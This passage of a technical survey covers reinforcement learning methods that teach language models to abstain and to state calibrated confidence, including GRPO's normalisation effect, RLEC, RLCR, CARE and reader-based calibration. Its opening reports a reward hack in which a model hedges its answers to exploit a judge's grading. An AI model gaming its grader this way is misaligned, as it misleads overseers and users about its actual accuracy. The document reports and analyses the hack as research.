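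Hedging is the easiest way to exploit a ternary reward. Gao and colleagues found that a model learned to give ambiguous replies when a judge had to label each one correct, wrong or abstaining. A reply that gave an answer but also expressed doubt could pass as correct if the answer was right and as an abstention if it was wrong. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, a reply graded this way earns p on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, this is more than the average of 2p − 1 for a plain answer or the 0 for abstaining.

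They closed the loophole by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sending only the remaining responses to the judge. A correct answer with an honest caveat then earns 0 instead of 1, so training discourages the caveat. A false claim accompanied by such a phrase also counts as an abstention. Asked what would happen after farmers had driven away the local hawks, a model trained with the ternary reward replied that the chicken population would likely increase, but that it didn't know the exact outcome. The expected answer was that mice and rats would multiply. The grader recorded an abstention even though the response made a prediction.

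## Training one model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. Writing the threshold in the prompt would be more convenient. The same model would then attempt a question it is unsure about for a user who asks for at least 30% confidence, and decline it for one who asks for at least 90%.

An evaluator can partly check whether a model follows a stated threshold t without knowing p, the model's probability of being correct. If the model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline that question at every higher threshold.

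### Stating the rule without training

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with prompts that stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered almost every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't make a question harder. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

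Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence in it reached the threshold that the penalty implied. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score. GPT-5-mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that makes different penalties comparable. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The gain shows that the models answered far too often, but it is weak evidence that their confidence identifies the answers worth keeping.

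The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds, though not enough. Moon's 12 small models barely responded to the threshold. Moon also compared decisions on each question across five thresholds. On average, the decisions on 13.5% of questions were inconsistent with any fixed estimate of p, such as declining at 0.5 but answering at 0.9. For one model the share was 40%.

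### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu and colleagues tried to train the behaviour directly in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), draws t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question and states the scoring rule in the prompt, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam.

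The model learned to abstain, but its abstention and error rates barely changed with t. It declined questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often answered fewer correctly than a model trained with the binary reward. At t = 1, where it should have declined every question, it still gave some wrong answers. Errors became rarer as training went on, but a stricter threshold didn't improve the ratio of correct answers to errors.

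Wu and colleagues concluded that sampling the threshold t creates a "noisy optimization landscape" in which the model has difficulty learning one strategy for all thresholds. They then switched to the reward on stated confidence that averages over thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried conditioning a single model on the penalty, but it responded only weakly. They argued that a model of limited capacity can't perform well under every penalty at once.

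### How GRPO cancels the penalty

He and colleagues found a more specific cause in GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains only two distinct rewards, separated by a gap g, and a share ρ of the responses get the higher one. The higher reward is then (1 − ρ)g above the mean, the lower one is ρg below it, and the standard deviation is g√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing gives

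higher reward: +√((1 − ρ)/ρ)

lower reward: −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The gap g cancels. In ERT, the threshold enters the reward through g, so the update no longer depends on the size of the penalty.

In a group of eight responses with six abstentions and two errors, an error penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) gives a mean reward of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each abstention gets an advantage of +0.58 and each error −1.73. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, but the mean and standard deviation are also nine times as large, so the advantages are the same.

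The cancellation could also explain why the ERT model declined questions at t = 0. At t = 0.01 an error loses only about 0.01 points, but after the division this penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a penalty of 99 would. The model therefore learns the same preference for abstaining over being wrong at almost every threshold drawn in training.

Groups that contain all three outcomes keep some information about the penalty. With one correct answer, two abstentions and five errors, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of abstaining from +0.71 to +1.21. In the ERT run by He and colleagues, however, such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Groups with eight equal rewards, which provide no training signal, eventually became the most common.

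Sampling 16 responses instead of eight did not fix ERT. On HotpotQA, the groups with three outcomes still disappeared quickly. On maths, more of these groups remained, but the abstention rates at different thresholds still largely overlapped, so the cancellation may not be the only cause.

### The same division makes forecasts overconfident

Turtel and colleagues had already blamed this division for extreme forecasts of real events. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested it in a simulation where they knew the true probabilities. They assigned 10,000 yes/no questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew the answers from those probabilities. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable parameters that determined a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, and they rewarded the forecasts with the log score.

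With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a true probability below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Removing the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards made the forecasts almost perfectly calibrated.

The second experiment used the language model Qwen3-4B and real biological data. The model forecast whether suppressing a given gene in human cells would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The test covered genes whose suppression was not in the training data.

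| Training algorithm | Simulation: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and neither divides by the group's standard deviation. If forecasts count as "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, all four algorithms were about equally accurate in each experiment, so an evaluation of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. (The GRPO figures for the gene experiments describe the end of training. Its reward on validation questions had started falling early on, so stopping sooner might have given a milder result.)

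Bereket and Leskovec show why the overconfidence feeds on itself. Let r(q, a) be the reward for forecast q when the outcome is a. In a large group, the average advantage of q is approximately

p · (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities when it doesn't. Once the forecasts cluster above one half, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for boldness. Under the log score the difference is almost sixfold when half the forecasts are 0.8 and half are 0.9, and it grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

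Their calculations show a similar bias for the Brier score, but they trained only with the log score. Others argue that the division helps training converge. It made little difference to accuracy when He and colleagues trained with the binary reward. 58.5% of test answers were correct with the division and 58.2% without it.

### How RLEC keeps the threshold in the reward

He et al. call their method RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets). It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so errors at high thresholds lead to larger updates.

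The second change multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which keeps those updates from dominating the training without altering when it pays to answer. With b = 0 the rewards are the original ones, and b = 1 gives the rescaled rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t. Here are the advantages in the earlier group of six abstentions and two errors:

| Treatment of the rewards | t = 0.5: abstention | Error | t = 0.9: abstention | Error |
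|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Not divided, b = 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +2.25 | −6.75 |
| Not divided, b = 1 | +0.13 | −0.38 | +0.23 | −0.68 |

The third change raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model first uses large differences in reward to learn to tell thresholds apart, then trains on smaller, more stable differences.

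He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with evidence removed. They drew the threshold t between 0 and 0.9, setting it to exactly 0 for a tenth of the examples, where they used the binary reward. The prompt asked the model to answer only if its confidence was at least t and otherwise to write "I am not sure."

Putting the division back made the abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 overlap almost completely, as in ERT. This is the best evidence for their explanation, although they ran each setting only once.

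Removing the division wasn't enough by itself, since the rates still stayed nearly identical across thresholds with b fixed at 1. He and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reward gap that depends on t, but that explanation holds only for groups made up of correct and wrong answers, whose rewards always differ by 1. The gap between an abstention and an error still grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as t does, so the rewards carried a weaker signal about t. With b fixed at 0, the model separated the thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b = 0.5, the separation appeared only after about 400 of roughly 590 training steps.

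Fixing b at either 0 or 0.5 gave better final calibration than the schedule, scoring 0.222 compared with 0.214. These scores are averaged over thresholds, with correct answers earning 1 − t and errors −t. He and colleagues chose the schedule because it better preserved accuracy when the model had to answer. The model trained with b = 1 learned to abstain but hardly distinguishes between thresholds, and it still scored 0.198, compared with 0.167 after binary-reward training. That increase is about two-thirds of RLEC's gain on this measure.

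Across eight benchmarks, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Together, these rates imply that correct answers fell from about 55% to 41% of all questions, and errors from 26% to 10%. Slightly fewer than half of the answers the model stopped giving were correct, so most of them were well worth withholding at a threshold of 0.9. But a model that fully followed the threshold would have been at least 90% accurate on the questions it still answered. The largest shortfalls were on facts recalled from memory.

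The model also responded to small changes in the threshold. He et al. varied t in steps of 0.01 on two AIME exams, sampling 1,024 responses per problem at each threshold. Abstention rose steadily with t, with some noise, and kept rising up to 0.95, beyond the training range. At low thresholds, raising t removed many errors but almost no correct answers.

They also trained a larger model with 30 billion parameters. When they let it reason for longer, it solved more of the hard maths problems and abstained less on maths at t = 0.9. Whether it abstained therefore depended on its ability as well as on the threshold in the prompt.

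### Trained decisions compared with a filter on confidence

A simpler alternative to stating the threshold t in the prompt is to filter out any answer whose estimated probability of being correct is below t. With this filter, raising t can never increase coverage, and no training on thresholds is necessary.

He and colleagues compared RLEC with a model trained by RLCR, whose answers they filtered by stated confidence. One measure was how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold t, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For the 4-billion-parameter models, this shortfall was 1.3 percentage points with RLEC and 9.0 with RLCR. The RLCR figure is almost certainly an artefact, because a model that answers nothing is given an accuracy of zero. A model that declines every question at t = 0.9 and meets every other target therefore has an average shortfall of exactly 0.9/10,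 or 9.0 points. The RLCR filter had a higher average score than RLEC, 0.235 against 0.214, with abstentions scored as zero.

At 30 billion parameters, RLEC had a higher average score than RLCR, 0.261 against 0.236. Its lead came mainly from closed-book factual questions, and RLCR scored slightly higher on four of the other six benchmarks. RLEC offers finer control, because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1. Moving the threshold from 0.82 to 0.88, for example, doesn't change the RLCR model's answers.

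Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a clearer advantage for filtering. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with stated thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They trained one version with a penalty that matched the stated threshold, and another on the same prompts with a penalty that always corresponded to 0.75.

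They also built two filters around the original model. For the first, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true, then used 500 labelled questions to convert the probability of the token "True" into a calibrated estimate of p. The second, a learned selector, is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled answers to judge whether a proposed answer is true.

| Method, on TriviaQA | Coverage | Errors among answers | Average score |
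|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Trained, penalty matches the threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Trained, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

Raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the first trained model's coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. Coverage fell by 2.2 points for the model with the fixed penalty, so there is no sign that matching the reward to the threshold taught the first model to use the threshold. The learned selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%, and the calibrated filter's coverage fell from 40% to almost zero because the filter rarely assigned a probability above 0.85.

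Terven and colleagues call their reinforcement learning results inconclusive, and RLEC's results suggest why the method failed here. They also left out the division, but their rewards of 1 − t, 0 and −t are RLEC's rewards with b = 1, the setting that failed to separate thresholds in the ablation. Terven and colleagues point out that when every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. Their runs were also far shorter, at about 12,000 sampled responses each, compared with roughly 1.2 million for RLEC. The selector was quicker to train, with three runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement learning runs.

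Supervised training can also teach a model to follow thresholds, but Moon found the result fragile. He fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to answer a question at threshold t only when a calibrated estimate of p exceeded t. After training at just two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. An external filter using the same kind of estimate still scored higher than the two-threshold model at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.75.

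Both versions stopped following the threshold after a small change in the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose to about 93%, from 1% for the two-threshold model and 5% for the other. An external filter would still have applied the threshold to the model's answers. He et al. tested RLEC with the same prompt template they used in training, so its response to the threshold may also depend on that wording.

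## Confidence that is calibrated but uninformative

Filtering answers by stated confidence works only if the confidence differs from question to question, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that. A model that states its average accuracy of 60% on every question has an expected calibration error of 0, but a threshold of 60% or lower keeps all its answers, and a higher one keeps none.

### Splitting the Brier score

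The Brier score can detect this failure. Take all the answers with the same stated confidence q. Let w be their share of all answers, A_q their accuracy, and A the model's overall accuracy. Within this group, the Brier score averages (q − A_q)² + A_q(1 − A_q), where the second term is the variance of the outcomes. The overall variance A(1 − A) is the average variance within groups plus the variance between their accuracies. Averaging the Brier score over all groups therefore gives

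Brier score = Σ w(q − A_q)² − Σ w(A_q − A)² + A(1 − A)

The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and 0 is best. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, and larger is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy and equals the Brier score of a model that always gives that accuracy as its confidence. ECE measures the same gaps as reliability, without squaring them, and ignores resolution.

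Suppose half of a model's questions are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.3. Here are three ways of stating confidence:

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Mean RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

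Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row. Three quarters of the correct answers come from easy questions, and seven eighths of the wrong ones come from hard questions. In the last two rows, a random correct answer therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one 66% of the time and ties with it 31% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.66 + 0.31/2 = 0.81.

Under RLCR, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct on each question earns the mean of p², while a model that always states its average accuracy earns the square of that average. The difference is the variance of p across questions, here 0.09. A model that always states the same confidence has therefore failed to learn the optimum, unless it can't tell its questions apart, in which case 0.6 is the best confidence it can state. The last row shows that RLCR gives a higher reward to an overconfident model that tells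 its questions apart than to a perfectly calibrated one that doesn't.

A reward based on ECE would give the first two rows the same score. A reward that only compared average confidence with average accuracy would be even worse, because a model could satisfy it by stating 0.3 on the easy questions and 0.9 on the hard ones.

### Collapse in trained models

Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model further, applying the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. The resulting model comes close to the first row of the table. Its ECE was 0.08, but its Brier score was 0.24 at 62% accuracy, the same as for a model that always states 0.62. Its confidence was roughly right on average but gave almost no information about individual questions. Another model, trained with half credit for abstaining and then told never to abstain, had a much higher ECE of 0.31 but ranked its answers better.

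*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. An RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.05, but its accuracy was 53.5% on the most confident tenth of its answers and 50.4% on the most confident half. A user could hardly have improved accuracy by keeping only the confident answers.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to how models state confidence before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per maths question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and most of the others gave one of a few high values. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC stayed flat, and the model still gave only a few distinct confidence values per question. After training,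 its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that a policy gradient can barely reinforce values the model rarely samples. If the model picks confidence value i with probability π_i, and that value earns u_i on average, the gradient on its logit (the raw score that sets π_i) is

π_i (u_i − J)

where J is the average reward over all values. Suppose p is 0.3, and the model states 0.9 in 99% of samples and 0.3 in 1%. Under the Brier score, the gradient towards 0.3 is about 0.0036, compared with 0.09 if the model sampled the two values equally often. In 72% of groups of 32 responses, the better value wouldn't appear at all.

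This makes learning slow but not impossible, since each increase in π_i strengthens the next update. The problem also seems milder in Wang and colleagues' benchmark results than in their training curves. Averaged over eight maths benchmarks, AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after RLCR, so the model got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### The one-decimal grid

A model's confidences can also spread across the scale but take only a few values. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the published RLCR model's confidences on maths in 100 bins and found only one-decimal values such as 0.8 and 0.9. The HotpotQA histograms of Damani and colleagues show RLCR using the whole scale, but their ten bins are too wide to show whether it used only one-decimal values there.

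The Brier score barely penalizes rounding, since rounding a calibrated confidence to one decimal place adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected penalty. Rounding can matter much more to a user who needs a low error rate, because a confidence threshold must keep or reject all answers with the same confidence together. On Big-Math, the RLCR model could answer only 0.1% of the questions when 15% errors were allowed, but 68.3% when 20% were allowed.

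A coarser confidence scale also makes it harder to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When Wang and colleagues trained RLCR models to use different confidence formats, AUROC on maths was 0.74 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities.

The grid also appears without calibration training. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports at most 12 distinct values per dataset when models state their confidence. Computing confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible digits, rather than from the digit it writes, gave at least 630 values. In one example, a user aiming for 98% accuracy had to reject 28.1% of the answers with this method, compared with 39.7% using the written number. The method needs no extra training, but it requires access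 to the token probabilities.

The written analyses can also be uninformative. RLCR's analyses stayed generic on maths problems, and Damani and colleagues found that a longer prompt asking for specific doubts didn't help. An analysis that would fit any solution provides no new basis for adjusting the model's confidence in a particular one.

### Teaching a wider range first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own outcome. With a success rate of 0.3, a correct response gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. These targets still average 0.3, so 0.3 remains the calibrated confidence for a model that can judge how hard the question is but not whether a particular response is correct.

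Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, equal numbers of examples were drawn for each target value. The model was trained on the confidence from every response but on the reasoning only from correct ones, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate mistakes.

On the maths benchmarks, starting RLCR from this model instead of the original lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 65.3% to 67.2%. The main drawback is the extra sampling and training. The targets are also not extreme enough for a model that can distinguish its correct answers from its errors. In the example, such a model should state confidences of nearly 1 and 0 instead of 0.65 and 0.15. The later reinforcement learning can correct this because its reward is still a proper score.

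### Rewards for ranking

Other groups reward the order of the confidences instead of their level. A common measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. A lower AURC is better, and errors among the most confident answers raise it most.

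Rodriguez and Rohrbach give an example with four answers ranked from most to least confident. If only the first and last are correct, the error rates over the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and the AURC, which is their mean, is 0.417. If only the middle two are correct, the AURC is 0.583. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, although the most confident answer is wrong in the second.

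Luo and colleagues turn this measure into a reward called RLSR. They pool 1,536 responses, 32 for each of 48 questions, and rank them from least to most confident. Each response's reward is a weight that grows with its rank, positive if the response is correct and negative if it is wrong. In a pool of four, the weights would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08.

| Qwen2.5-7B, in-domain | HotpotQA: AURC | ECE | Accuracy of top tenth | Maths: AURC | ECE | Accuracy of top tenth |
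|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% |

RLSR ranked its answers better than RLCR did but was less calibrated. This trade-off is expected because RLSR's reward depends only on the order of the confidences, so 0.99 and 0.98 earn the same reward as 0.9 and 0.3. Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. Users therefore need labelled examples to find out what error rate a given confidence implies.

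The reward may also teach the model to rank its responses less precisely than intended. The total reward for a pool is highest when the model ranks its responses by p, but GRPO credits each response only with its own reward. A response with weight v receives an average reward of (2p − 1)v, so whenever p exceeds one half, it receives the most at the top of the ranking, whether p is 0.55 or 0.99. The C3RL bonus has the same limitation.

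When Rodriguez and Rohrbach used Luo and colleagues' reward in their own setup, the resulting model had a worse AURC than RLCR on HotpotQA (0.086 against 0.061) and maths (0.217 against 0.193). On Big-Math, the model could not answer any questions if the error rate had to stay within 15%, but it could answer 83.7% of them if the limit was 20%, as one would expect if many answers were tied at the highest confidence. The two groups used different RLCR models and evaluation setups, and each found its own method to be better than RLCR. It is therefore still uncertain whether a pure ranking reward is better than RLCR.

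### Rewards for coverage at a chosen error rate

Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method, CARE, pools 384 maths responses and finds the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit. It rewards correct answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalizes wrong answers above it and correct answers below it. Both rewards and penalties grow with distance from the threshold. CARE repeats this for seven error limits from 0% to 25% and adds the results to RLCR's two terms. Two further rewards encourage the model to use the whole confidence scale and avoid repeating the same values.

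Over many similar answers, the confidence that earns the best Brier score is p, the probability that an answer is correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that the Brier score pushes confidence to 0 or 1, but this is true only of a single answer. Their coverage term pulls more strongly towards the extremes. At any fixed threshold, it gives the highest average reward to a confidence of 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below, while the diversity rewards push the model to spread out its confidences.

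In the maths ablations, removing the Brier term made little difference, but removing either the whole-scale reward or the coverage reward clearly hurt performance. The table shows the share of questions each model could answer with an error rate of at most 5%.

| Training reward | Share answered | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.8% | 0.193 |
| CARE | 42.4% | 0.125 |
| CARE without the Brier term | 40.3% | 0.121 |
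| CARE without the whole-scale reward | 20.1% | 0.147 |
| CARE without the coverage reward | 16.3% | 0.193 |

Without the coverage reward, the diversity rewards broke some of the ties between confidence scores but left AURC no better than under RLCR. Spreading out the scores doesn't make them informative, and a model with a 0.6 chance of being correct on every question would get a higher reward by reporting different scores anyway.

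CARE and RLCR were both 73.1% accurate. But CARE's confidences, like RLSR's, needn't match the probability of being correct. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest rescaling them afterwards with a function that preserves their order, which again requires labelled data. They also warn that too much weight on the coverage reward can teach the model to give terrible answers with zero confidence. The gain at strict error limits was much smaller on Gemma 4 E2B, which could answer only 0.7% of the maths questions with at most 5% errors, but 37.7% with at most 10%.

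The pool has to include responses to different questions. With only the 32 responses to a single question, CARE had an AURC of 0.199, no better than RLCR. Adding thousands of older responses also failed, probably because they came from earlier versions of the model.

### Ruling out the failure

Papers should report accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE. Readers can use the accuracy A to calculate A(1 − A), the Brier score of a model that reports confidence A for every answer. A Brier score clearly below this value means the confidences carry information about individual answers. Informative confidences can still score above it if they are too high or too low overall, so AUROC is also needed.

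These figures should be reported separately for each dataset. If a model's confidence is 0.9 on every question in an easy dataset and 0.5 on every question in a hard one, pooling the two produces an AUROC above 0.5, even though its confidence doesn't separate correct from incorrect answers within either dataset. ECE can also look good by accident. The confidence of Damani and colleagues' RLVR model was between 85% and 100% on almost every question, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was about 90%. Ma and colleagues warn that a fall in ECE during training may also mean only that accuracy has risen towards a fixed level of confidence.

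AUROC doesn't show whether a model's confidences fall on a coarse grid, since the model in the worked example reached 0.81 with only two values. Papers should therefore report the number of distinct confidences, or the share of answers that use the five most common values, as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations* does. If the model is meant for selective use, they should also report its coverage at a fixed error rate.

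Coverage figures should also be reported with the number of answers behind them. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds for 75% accuracy on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on another 1,273. RLSR met the target with 30 of 38 answers correct (78.9%), while RLCR missed it with 13 of 18 (72.2%). These samples are too small to show that one method controls errors better than the other.

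## Calibrating long-form text through the forecasts of its readers

The methods so far mostly attach one confidence to one answer, but a paragraph contains many claims. Suppose a short biography contains four claims that are each 95% likely to be true and one that is 20% likely. The average is 80%, but if the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 16%. A reader can't tell from either number which claim to doubt. The number of claims also depends on how the text is divided, since "born in Leeds in 1950" can count as one claim or two.

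*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by scoring the forecasts people make after reading the text.

### Calibration as a property of the reader

A reader asks a model for a paragraph and later faces a question that the paragraph may help answer. The reader then assigns a probability to each possible answer. Band and colleagues call the model linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated. They measure calibration only for the answer the reader thinks most likely.

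A paragraph can express doubt in percentages, in phrases such as "fairly sure", or by listing rival answers. Its calibration depends only on the forecast a reader makes from it, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

The definition is useful because people act on forecasts. A reader who can act on an answer or refrain is like a model that may abstain, and the losses from the possible outcomes again determine a confidence threshold for acting. Building on earlier work in decision theory, Band and colleagues show that if the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold on them does better on average. The reader can also calculate the expected loss in advance.

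### The training loop

Band and colleagues train Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. An invented example shows the steps.

Each training example starts with a trivia question and its answer from TriviaQA. Another language model turns the question into a request for a paragraph. For example, "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" becomes "Write a paragraph about the designer of the Harrow Bridge."

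In the supervised stage, the base model writes eight paragraphs for each request. Suppose Ruth Alder is named as a bridge's designer in six of them and Tom Birch in two. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, merges the eight into one paragraph whose stated confidence matches these frequencies: "I estimate a 75% chance that Ruth Alder designed the bridge and a 25% chance that Tom Birch did. I am fairly sure that it opened in the 1930s." Fine-tuning on 10,000 requests and their merged paragraphs teaches the model to write this way in a single attempt.

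**The simulated reader.** The share of samples that give an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is right. Suppose that when the samples split six to two, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time and the other 40%. To correct such errors, Band and colleagues need a reader's forecasts, which they simulate with two small models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the answers that the paragraph offers to the question, and the other gives each a probability based on the paragraph alone. Here they should return 0.75 for Alder and 0.25 for Birch.

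The reward for a paragraph has two terms. The first is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This is the log score, which is proper. Probabilities below 0.0001 are raised to 0.0001, so this term is never below −9.21. The second term subtracts 5 times the difference between 1 and the sum of the reader's probabilities. Without it, a paragraph could earn the maximum reward by leading the reader to give probability 1 to both Alder and Birch.

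| What the paragraph says | Reward if Alder is right | Reward if Birch is right | Average at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder designed it | 0 | −9.21 | −3.68 |
| 75% Alder, 25% Birch | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.73 |
| 60% Alder, 40% Birch | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| No designer named | −14.21 | −14.21 | −14.21 |

(Band and colleagues also add a constant 5 to every reward, which doesn't change the order.)

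The reinforcement learning stage uses PPO on 40,000 further questions to make high-scoring paragraphs more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The model gradually moves from 75/25 towards 60/40.

As in forecasting, the model can't change the outcome it is scored on, so the reward needs no separate correctness term. The reward also penalizes omitting the answer more than any other choice in the table.

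The reward still has a small bias towards overconfidence. Suppose the chances are 60% for Alder, 30% for Birch and 10% for someone the model can't name. A paragraph that reserves 10% for "someone else" earns at most −1.59 on average, while one that gives Alder 67% and Birch 33% earns −1.49. When the designer is someone else, the reader gives the correct name a probability of zero either way, so reserving the 10% never increases the reward. The proof that the reward is proper assumes that a paragraph can lead the reader to any set of probabilities, including one that gives the unnamed designer some probability.

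### Results on trivia, science and biographies

Band and colleagues compare their model with one trained by reinforcement learning only to include the correct answer. That model's paragraphs contain no confidence statements, so the simulated evaluation assigns them a confidence of 100%, and their ECE equals the error rate. The supervised stage alone and the merged summaries it imitates are more demanding comparisons, though the summaries require eight paragraphs and a call to Claude for every request. Each cell below gives accuracy and then ECE.

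| | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.3%, 0.37 | 64.1%, 0.36 | 56.1%, 0.44 | 38.0%, 0.62 | 39.9%, 0.60 |
| Supervised stage only | 61.0%, 0.17 | 62.5%, 0.16 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 44.5%, 0.30 |
| Both stages | 64.7%, 0.11 | 65.7%, 0.09 | 56.9%, 0.21 | 38.9%, 0.34 | 46.8%, 0.27 |
| Merged summaries | 63.7%, 0.11 | 64.5%, 0.10 | 57.9%, 0.30 | 40.4%, 0.37 | – |

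On TriviaQA, single paragraphs from the fully trained model were as well calibrated as the merged summaries. GPT-4, given eight examples of merged summaries, was about as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12, but much more accurate, at 80.4%. The readers' forecasts covered a wide range of confidences, so the model had not just learned to convey its average accuracy.

Jeopardy is another trivia set, so the good result there is only weak evidence of transfer. SciQ contains school and introductory college science questions, and BioASQ contains questions written by biomedical experts. Reinforcement learning still improved calibration on both, but the remaining error grew as the questions got harder. At 39% accuracy, an ECE of 0.34 almost certainly means the text still conveyed far too much confidence.

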